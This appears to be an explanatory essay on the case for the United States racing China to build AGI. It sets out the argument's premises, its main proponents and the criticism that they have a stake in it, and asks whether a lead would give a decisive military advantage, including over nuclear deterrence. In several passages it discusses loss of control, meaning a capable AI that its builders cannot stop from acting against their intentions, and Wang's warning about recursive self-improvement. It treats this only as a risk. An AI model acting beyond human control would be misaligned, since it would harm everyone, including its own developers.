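# The security case for racing to AGI before China

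## What the argument claims and who makes it

The racing argument is that the United States and its allies must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, because whoever has it first could dominate everyone else. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work. American security writers, officials and AI executives have made this argument since 2024. They use it to support very different policies, including a ban on selling advanced chips to China, a national AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and lighter regulation of AI companies.

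### Terms and setting

The leading AI systems are large models, each made up of a vast set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers produce the weights by training the model on data, which takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power (mainly from advanced chips) that AI needs for training and everyday use. Alignment is the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, its builders may be unable to stop it from acting against their intentions, an outcome researchers call loss of control.

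Writers define AGI differently. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and sets a higher standard. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and describes a model that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

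Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans. Proponents of racing usually expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, since AGI could do AI research itself and each generation of models would help build the next (an "intelligence explosion"). Much of the argument depends on this expectation, because the military dominance they describe comes from superintelligence, and AGI matters to them as a fast route to it.

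Since September 2026 the word "superintelligence" has also had a much looser official sense in the United States. On September 29, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", except in statutes. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order borrows its definition from an existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Agencies have mostly complied, though the State and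 Energy Departments still use both terms, sometimes on the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old name. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models close to superintelligence in the usual sense, which is the sense that matters for the racing argument.

American fear of losing an AI race to China is older than the argument about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls that limited China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and three ideas then became popular in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a lasting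 advantage. With these ideas, a general contest with China over technology became a race to reach AGI first.

### The argument in six steps

Stated in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI gives its first possessor a decisive advantage, meaning superiority so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could no longer resist.
2. China can get there first.
3. An authoritarian state that got there first would dominate others.
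4. The United States and its allies could control what they build.
5. No pause or treaty would hold.
6. Therefore the United States and its allies must get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to asserting all six in one place. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He argues that China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and argues from its record. In his view, a dictator whose army and police were obedient machines would have no coup or revolt to fear, so the regime might become permanent, a condition called lock-in. A safety treaty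 "seems fanciful" to him because a state that secretly broke it would gain so much.

Aschenbrenner (2024) is more cautious about premise 4. He calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last part of *Situational Awareness*, he describes the risks as "manageable", as long as nobody tries to improvise.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If premise 1 is wrong and AGI resembles stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, second place would be harmful but survivable, and the "must" in the conclusion would no longer follow. Aschenbrenner grants that the United States could fall behind in one or two such technologies and make up the difference elsewhere. If China had no real prospect of reaching AGI first (premise 2), American developers could move as slowly as safety work required. If a Chinese government with AGI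 left other countries alone (premise 3), the United States would lose markets and prestige by coming second, but not its independence. If both sides could verify a pause (premise 5), it would protect each from the other without either having to win.

Unlike the other premises, premise 4 would turn the argument into a case against racing if it were false. If nobody can control the system, whoever wins the race will build something that harms everyone, including the winner, and racing only makes that happen sooner.

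None of the premises has to be certain, however. A proponent can grant that China will probably lose anyway and still think the remaining risk too large to accept. A rough comparison shows the trade-off. Let *q* be the amount by which racing lowers the probability of Chinese dominance, and *r* the amount by which it raises the probability of loss of control. Let *D* and *C* stand for how bad those two outcomes would be. Then racing is worthwhile only if

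*q* × *D* > *r* × *C*.

In an invented example, racing lowers the probability of Chinese dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the probability of loss of control by 5. Racing would then be worthwhile if Chinese dominance were more than a quarter as bad as loss of control. If racing instead raised the probability of loss of control by 20 points, it would be worthwhile only if Chinese dominance were worse than loss of control. Doubts about premises 1, 2 or 3 reduce the expected benefit of racing, and doubts about premise 4 increase the expected harm. Premise 5 is that no other policy would reduce both dangers together.

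The premises are also in tension. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive, which supports premises 1 and 5 because both the prize and the temptation to cheat on a treaty would be enormous. But in a race that close, nobody could stop for safety work without risking defeat, which weakens premise 4. He recognizes this problem and expects that with a two-month lead, the United States would go through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. With a "healthy lead" of about two years, it could spend some of the time on alignment, for instance by delaying six months at a critical point.

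So he defends a wide lead more than an early finish, and a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Export controls and better security at the AI labs are meant to slow the rival. Relying on a wide lead also makes premise 2 harder to defend, because China has to be close enough to threaten the United States, yet far enough behind for a two-year lead to be attainable.

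### Four kinds of proponent

People who agree that America must win disagree about what winning is and what the government should do about it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner is among those who want the state to take charge. In June 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* summarised his 165 pages, including the forecast that superintelligence will become the US's most important national defence project. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The argument also appears in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, calls for a war philosophy that would let the "Free World" win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that a winner would still face.

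Amodei favors a coalition of democracies, the "entente", an idea he credits to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the new administration to secure a historic lead for the free world. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most sciences by 2027. A year later, when Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

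Unlike most of the others, Amodei also worries about what the winners might do with powerful AI. He ranks the actors who might use it to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, and he includes AI companies on the list. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright.

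Legislators and officials tend to speak of dominance in AI generally and seldom mention AGI. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said on 25 June 2026 that AI could create a superhero or a supervillain. He cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race". Quaggin (2026), who reported the event in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, noted that two days earlier the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" in AI. People who make such remarks assume premise 3 and leave premise 1 vague.

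Some officials have rejected the version of premise 1 that matters here. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, defines victory as the world running on American technology. He has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Amodei wants to keep those chips out of China. Both men want to win the race, but they favor opposite chip policies because they disagree about whether it has an end point.

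Industry figures who oppose regulation have cited the race mainly as a reason for the government not to interfere. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, was buying a full page of The Washington Post for 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. The page read: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

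A code below the slogan led to Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, in which Wang said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. He asked for five things: more federal spending on compute and data, a task force to clear regulatory obstacles for the AI workforce, government agencies ready for AI by 2027, an energy plan, and a framework that ensured safety "without stifling innovation". He fits this group imperfectly because, as part of that framework, he wanted a federal standards agency to develop tests for advanced models. He did not mention AGI or losing control of it.

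Wang has since raised the second subject himself. By November 2026 he was chief AI officer at Meta, and he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without limits. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as rejecting any "handover" of society to AI and denying that the outcome is inevitable. He was objecting to an unconstrained process, so he was not retracting the advertisement. But one of the best-known advocates of racing has now publicly expressed serious doubts about premise 4.

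"China hawk" is a poor name for the four groups taken together. Aschenbrenner calls his own view "AGI Realism" and contrasts it with the views of "doomers", who would pause AI, and "e/accs", who favour acceleration but in his opinion do not take AGI seriously. Amodei writes that he is not singling China out from animus, and that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia and a critic of the racers, rejects the label most bluntly. He complained that people wear "China hawk" like a badge of honour and called it "a badge of shame". Domino Theory's *Jensen Huang Crosses a Line* replied by citing China's detention of Uyghurs and its pressure on Taiwan, both of which predate the argument over chips. "Entente" is a gentler label, but the physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people who discuss the strategy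 in private call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

### Chronology

Several of these dates come from Transformer's history.

- **June 2023:** Andreessen publishes his essay against AI safety regulation.
- **4 June 2024:** Aschenbrenner releases *Situational Awareness*.
- **October 2024:** Amodei proposes the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- **November 2024:** A congressional commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI.
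- **6 January 2025:** Amodei and Pottinger call for a historic American lead.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's AI order; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **21 January 2025:** Wang's advertisement appears.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs an order to "sustain and enhance" American global dominance in AI.
- **July 2025:** The White House's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.
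- **January 2026:** Trump eases the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.
- **26 January 2026:** Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- **March 2026:** China's new Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence".
- **25 June 2026:** Mast and Banks speak at the Hudson Institute.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.
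- **22 November 2026:** Wang warns that humans could lose control of superintelligence.
- **Week to 6 December 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders asks Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### The criticism from interest

Many of the people who warn about the race stand to gain from it, Transformer argues. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won defence contracts in the same period, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI." A year later the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI. Meta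 funded a group whose advertisements warned of Chinese competition while its head attacked state AI laws.

Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the proposals OpenAI submitted for the AI Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI cites the rivalry in support of every policy request, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Wang's letter also touches on his company's business. He complained that the government spent about 90% of its AI money on algorithms, while leading companies put about 60% into compute and 30% into data, the product Scale sold.

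Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Axios had already cautioned that he was "not a disinterested party", and he mentions a large, leveraged bet on Nvidia in early 2023. Anthropic also faces accusations of self-interest. According to The Decoder, some critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. In July 2026 Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, would shield companies like his from competition. He said that this had "never been my goal" and that he did not support a ban, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

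The general reply is that having an interest in an argument's success does not make the argument false. Transformer acknowledges that some proponents are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Someone convinced that AGI is near has good reason to buy chip and energy stocks, so Aschenbrenner's fund is at least as consistent with honest belief as with salesmanship, though it does give him a stake in persuading others.

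Both sides also have financial interests, so ignoring everyone with money at stake would exclude a good part of each. Nvidia profits from sales to China, and in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) Huang dismisses the notion of "a race with an endpoint". Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that it credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking.

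The criticism does carry weight against factual claims that an audience must take on trust. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and he wrote in his letter that the Chinese government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. The two figures measure different things, and he gives no source for the second in the letter. Premise 2 depends heavily on such figures, whereas anyone can follow and test the reasoning behind premise 1.

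## Whether the first to AGI would gain a decisive advantage

Defenders of premise 1, that the first to AGI would gain a decisive advantage, rely mostly on a chain of cause and effect, supported by one historical example and some simple arithmetic. The chain's claim that automated research would speed up weapons development is plausible, but it is much harder to show that a lead of a few months would let one nuclear power disarm another.

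### What makes an advantage decisive

A decisive advantage, unlike an ordinary military edge, would remove a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten terrible damage in return. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a state as having such an advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025; Wang is the Alexandr Wang of the newspaper advertisement) distinguishes two outcomes that the argument for racing often conflates. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would remain intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it would also overturn the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Subnuclear dominance would matter enormously to a place like Taiwan, which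 has no nuclear weapons, but it would not let China or the United States dictate terms to the other. Most of the familiar examples of AI in war, such as drone swarms and faster targeting, would provide subnuclear dominance at most.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper critical of racing, points out that a state might do more for its economic leadership by spreading AGI through its economy than by leading its development. If AI spread gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. The paper therefore tests the premise of a decisive advantage on superintelligence, where the case is clearest, and argues that even superintelligence would provide one only under certain conditions. One is that it must destroy a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

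### Aschenbrenner's mechanism

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is still the fullest account of how the first to AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Once AI can do research, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, to work day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to fitting the military advances of the twentieth century into less than ten years. Armies would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision strike soon after that.

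The leading country would then have to build the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics, so that robots can staff factories and build more robots. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30%, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), offers some support for such rates. It cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, or grows about 26% a year, if training an AGI takes no more than 2,500 times the computing used for the largest models so far. Aschenbrenner pictures the leading country with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

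Aschenbrenner's argument ends with superintelligence overcoming an enemy's nuclear forces. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Swarms of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate enemy territory to locate and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy had left. He adds that superintelligence might find an entirely new method, such as deactivating warheads from a distance. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that "many frictions" could slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike abilities.

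### The Gulf War and the arithmetic of a lead

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. He writes that attacking such positions normally takes three to five times the defender's numbers, and that the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with a longer range at night and through dust.

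To apply this to superintelligence, he has to convert years of lead into years of technological progress. If a century of military progress takes a decade, each year of lead equals ten years of technology. A country two or three years ahead would then have a 20- to 30-year technological advantage, as in the Gulf War. The table shows how large an advantage shorter leads would give at that pace, and how fast technology would have to advance for each lead to produce a 20-year gap.

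| Lead | Gap at a century per decade | Pace needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 120 years of progress per year |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 years of progress per year |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years of progress per year |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 years of progress per year |
| 3 years | 30 years | 6.7 years of progress per year |

Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could reproduce the Gulf War. If each year of lead gives ten years of technology, two or three years would be enough, but one year would give only half of the smallest gap he mentions. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put the American lead at six to nine months, which would equal five to seven and a half years of technology. That is a useful advantage, but gaps of that size already exist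 between opposing militaries.

He also claims that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but a century of progress per decade is too slow to support this, because two months would be worth less than two years of technology. For two months to equal even the lower end of the Gulf War gap, a century of progress would have to take ten months. The claim therefore depends on a separate premise, a fast intelligence explosion, which Aschenbrenner states as a condition. In his scenario, the two sides are months apart, but one has AI at roughly human level and the other has AI far beyond it. The side that is ahead might not need to build much. He suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down the other side's forces, or that smaller drone swarms could threaten every enemy leader with instant death.

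The war is also a weaker precedent than it looks from the casualty figures. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. Most importantly, the 20-to-30-year gap was between weapons that soldiers already had and had trained with. A country that leads in research gains a military lead only after it has tested, paid for, built and deployed the results.

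The more recent American war with Iran shows how much a weaker side can still do. In an interview with Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, largely accepted public claims that by May American forces had sunk Iran's navy and destroyed its air force and air defences. Iran was still fighting, with one-way attack drones and robotic boats that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Aschenbrenner had used Iran as a second example of technological superiority, because Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of some 300 missiles in an earlier attack. Together, the two cases suggest that superior technology is more reliable at destroying equipment than at making a government give in. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that hypothetical AGI "wonder-weapons"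 would dramatically change war but leave in place several constraints on turning military power into political results.

### Research, factories and armies

It is uncertain whether the tenfold acceleration would happen at all. Pruet and colleagues found few measurements of AI's effect on science as of February 2026 and "no sound ability to project into the future", although they thought the case that AI would advance science substantially was getting stronger. They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same ratio as Aschenbrenner's. They also cite the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if good predictions from wrong theories let researchers keep those theories for longer.

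In August 2024, Kannegieter disputed the argument's first step, Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. He argued that it rested on unproven assumptions, above all that language models could reason. At the time, GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. Kannegieter also expected shortages of good training data, and cited surveys in which AI researchers thought work like their own would not have an even chance of being automated until 2060.

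Much of that evidence is now out of date. A few months after the article, developers found that models did far better on hard problems when given more time to reason before answering, and Pruet and colleagues describe models that solve some advanced mathematical problems and forecast world events about as well as experts. Two of Kannegieter's objections have held up better. A research system that sometimes makes things up and then builds on them can go badly wrong over a long project. Much expertise has also never been written down, which matters for weapons because a factory can do little with a design if it lacks the skill to make it. He was also right that when AGI arrives affects policy. If AGI were a decade further off, it could be just as decisive, but governments would have ten more years for safety research and building trust with rivals.

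Even if research were rapid, slow factories would limit how quickly it led to new weapons. Brose told Douthat that over ten years the United States roughly tripled its spending on weapons such as Patriot and Tomahawk missiles, but production of the critical munitions he described rose by only 14% or 23%. In the first days and weeks of the Iran war, the United States reportedly fired about eight years' worth of Tomahawk production. Brose sells cheaper weapons, so he has a reason to stress the failings of expensive ones. Still, the gap between spending and output suggests that today's industry would struggle to turn research into arms quickly.

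Armed forces also have to learn to use the AI they get. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well institutions absorb it.

One reply from proponents is that AI itself will remove the bottleneck, because robots that build robots do not need a trained workforce or a decade of contracts. This may be right eventually, but it makes the timetable longer, because the existing economy has to build the first robot factories with the permits, mines and power stations it already has. A country that is months ahead in AI may spend those months building them.

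Some military advantages, such as cyberattacks, are software and hardly need factories. Pruet and colleagues describe another that depends on how many moves ahead an AI can plan. Some military operations contain traps, in which a move looks attractive until its consequences show up several decisions later. If only one side's AI can see that far ahead, it can set traps that the other side will repeatedly fall into. This advantage would appear suddenly, once the AI could plan far enough ahead, and it would work with the ships and trucks that the side already had. A small lead in AI could therefore become a large military lead. It might not defeat a nuclear deterrent, however, because a country that has lost every conventional battle can still launch its missiles.

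### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

According to Goldstein and Salib in Lawfare, the United States and the Soviet Union stayed out of total war because whichever attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. Submarines are the hardest part of a second-strike force to attack because they are hard to find. Three NATO countries and Russia treat this difficulty as a central pillar of deterrence, according to Pruet and colleagues.

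Their paper makes the most careful version of the claim that AI could expose submarines. If by 2030 AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, the science would be far ahead by the time the last of twelve planned American *Columbia*-class submarines first went on patrol. It would be fifty years beyond where people would have expected it to be when that submarine retired. Some relevant research already exists. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they need extreme cold. If AI helped chemists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, navies could spread such sensors across large areas of ocean. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

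An attacker that could find submarines would still have to destroy or disable nearly every weapon at about the same time. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the guests argue that even a strike that was 95% effective would change little, because the remaining 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do immense damage to the United States.

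Destroying an entire nuclear arsenal would require near-perfect reliability against each warhead. If a hypothetical country had 600 warheads, an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, and each attempt were independent, the chance of destroying all 600 would be about 0.2%. At 99.9% per warhead, it would be about 55%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.99% per warhead.

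Those calculations hold only if each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders could disable many weapons at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this may be the most plausible way to disable an arsenal. According to Rodriguez's account of the interview, a command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from AI-targeted strikes, but the digital links between the leadership and its weapons are not. Some states, however, have systems designed to retaliate even after they lose their command networks. An attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target, so it would risk retaliation against its own cities by relying on malware it had never used there.

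*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula for that gamble. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the initial cost, and *π* the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can respond. The attacker breaks even when

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0,

so the smallest prize worth attacking for is

*V\** = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

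Leaving out the initial cost, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from failure. At 50% the prize must at least equal the damage, and at 95% it need only be about a nineteenth as large. A leader who reasoned purely by averages might therefore take a 95% chance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most real leaders would insist on a certainty that AI cannot give them. They may well be right, though their argument relies more on their reading of political psychology than on technical limits.

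The same paper treats the AGI race as a different kind of contest, with no second strike to fear, because it assumes that whoever first attains AGI dominates everyone else in every domain, provided the AGI is aligned with its owner. The model helps work out what follows if premise 1 is true, but it gives no independent reason to believe premise 1.

Better evidence for the proponents comes from the cost of weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading nation could then quickly build what it needs to attack a nuclear arsenal, while a nation with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts much of this analysis. Among other ways, it says AI could undermine deterrence through better intelligence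 about the location of submarines and missiles, and through fast autonomous attacks on command systems. But it concludes that the danger to nuclear stability is a reason to slow down, because a race leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate limits.

Defenders of deterrence can point out that the target would adapt. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if superintelligence planned them, and AI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. The outcome then depends on whether hiding and hardening weapons stays cheaper than finding and destroying them. On present evidence, an AI-assisted disarming strike is a serious possibility for a country that holds a large lead for years and has time to build what the strike requires, but it looks very unlikely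 to succeed for a country a few months ahead.

### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

Even a modest lead would be worth a great deal if the loser could never catch up. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". Brose has argued that the United States could never recover a lost lead, and the columnist Marc Thiessen took up the claim in The Washington Post on 17 September 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* says "Falling behind may mean never catching up", but it also says, less guardedly, that Americans would not regain their sovereignty "in our lifetimes".

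The reasoning behind these claims is that if better AI speeds up AI research, the leader improves faster and the gap grows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a scenario in which middle powers never catch up, provided that model development keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and that advanced models can rapidly improve themselves. In that scenario, however, China is one of the powers that pull ahead.

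Compounding alone does not make a lead permanent. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, one year behind. If progress accelerates, the gap in capability keeps growing, but China still reaches each American milestone a year later. If there are limits to what technology can do, progress eventually slows and the gap shrinks. The lead lasts forever only if something stops the follower from advancing. The leader might use its temporary superiority to do this, through sabotage or coercion. But then the lead is permanent because it was already decisive, and the claim about recovery adds nothing to premise 1.

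The follower can also take shortcuts to catch up. Elbaum (2026) worries in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy the abilities of publicly released American models by training on their outputs, without ever breaching the Pentagon's systems. Spies could shorten the delay further, and some scholars reviewed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If a rival's AI were good enough, it might even rediscover the physics and mathematics behind secret weapons on its own. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outsiders rediscovered it and published it.

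Proponents can reply that a lab could keep its best system to itself, behind strong security, which would leave others much less to copy. This is one reason Aschenbrenner puts so much emphasis on securing the labs. In a fast intelligence explosion, a copy that arrived six months later might also be too late to matter. Both points are fair, but they mean that a lasting advantage would depend on secrecy and rapid progress, and being first doesn't guarantee either one.

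Brose's own experience with weapons suggests otherwise. In the May interview he said that whatever the United States fields is "inherently going to give us a fleeting advantage", because its adversaries are capable and adapt constantly. He concluded that a military has to keep learning and fielding new systems. His claim about AI can still be true if AI behaves differently from every weapon it helps to build. That is possible because AI, unlike a drone, can improve itself, but the claim needs an argument to support it.

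### Lead in what?

The arguments so far have treated "the lead" as a single quantity, which Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, thinks is a mistake. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to an essay in which Amodei said that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei leaves out the steps between a better model and military domination.

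Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and energy. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says China may be years ahead in deploying AI and in public trust of it. Bauschard proposes testing any supposed lead by asking whether it works reliably outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, can spread at scale, and will survive the next model release. In his example, a lead would pass if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

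Amodei's drone example holds up less well under these questions, because a country also has to mine the minerals, make the components, build the drones and get them to the battlefield. If drones decide the next war, a country with a slightly worse AI model and far more factories might win it.

Proponents have a good answer to part of this objection. Pruet and colleagues note that leading models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. If this continues, the group that crosses one important threshold first will probably cross many others first too. Superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense would also be good at engineering, logistics and factory design, which Bauschard says leaderboards don't measure. But Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. Each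 side could then lead in areas that mattered to the other. Even an all-round lead in models would leave Bauschard's question about scale unanswered, because a country with a good factory design still needs the steel to build it.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It does not treat dominance as automatic. Allowing for losses improves on the usual form of premise 1, in which the first to AGI can only gain.

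Pruet and colleagues give examples of how a leader could lose. It might spend heavily on the wrong kind of AI and fall behind a rival that chose better. AI-designed substitutes might destroy the value of resources it controls, much as Germany's process for making ammonia reduced the need for natural saltpetre in explosives. Better inference by machines could also expose its secrets. Anne Neuberger, whom they interviewed, worried that enemies would use patterns in American operations to find American forces.

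### When a rival believes the premise

Belief in Premise 1 could lead to war even if the premise is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which is a strong reason for caution. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the paper argues that a state might do so again, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

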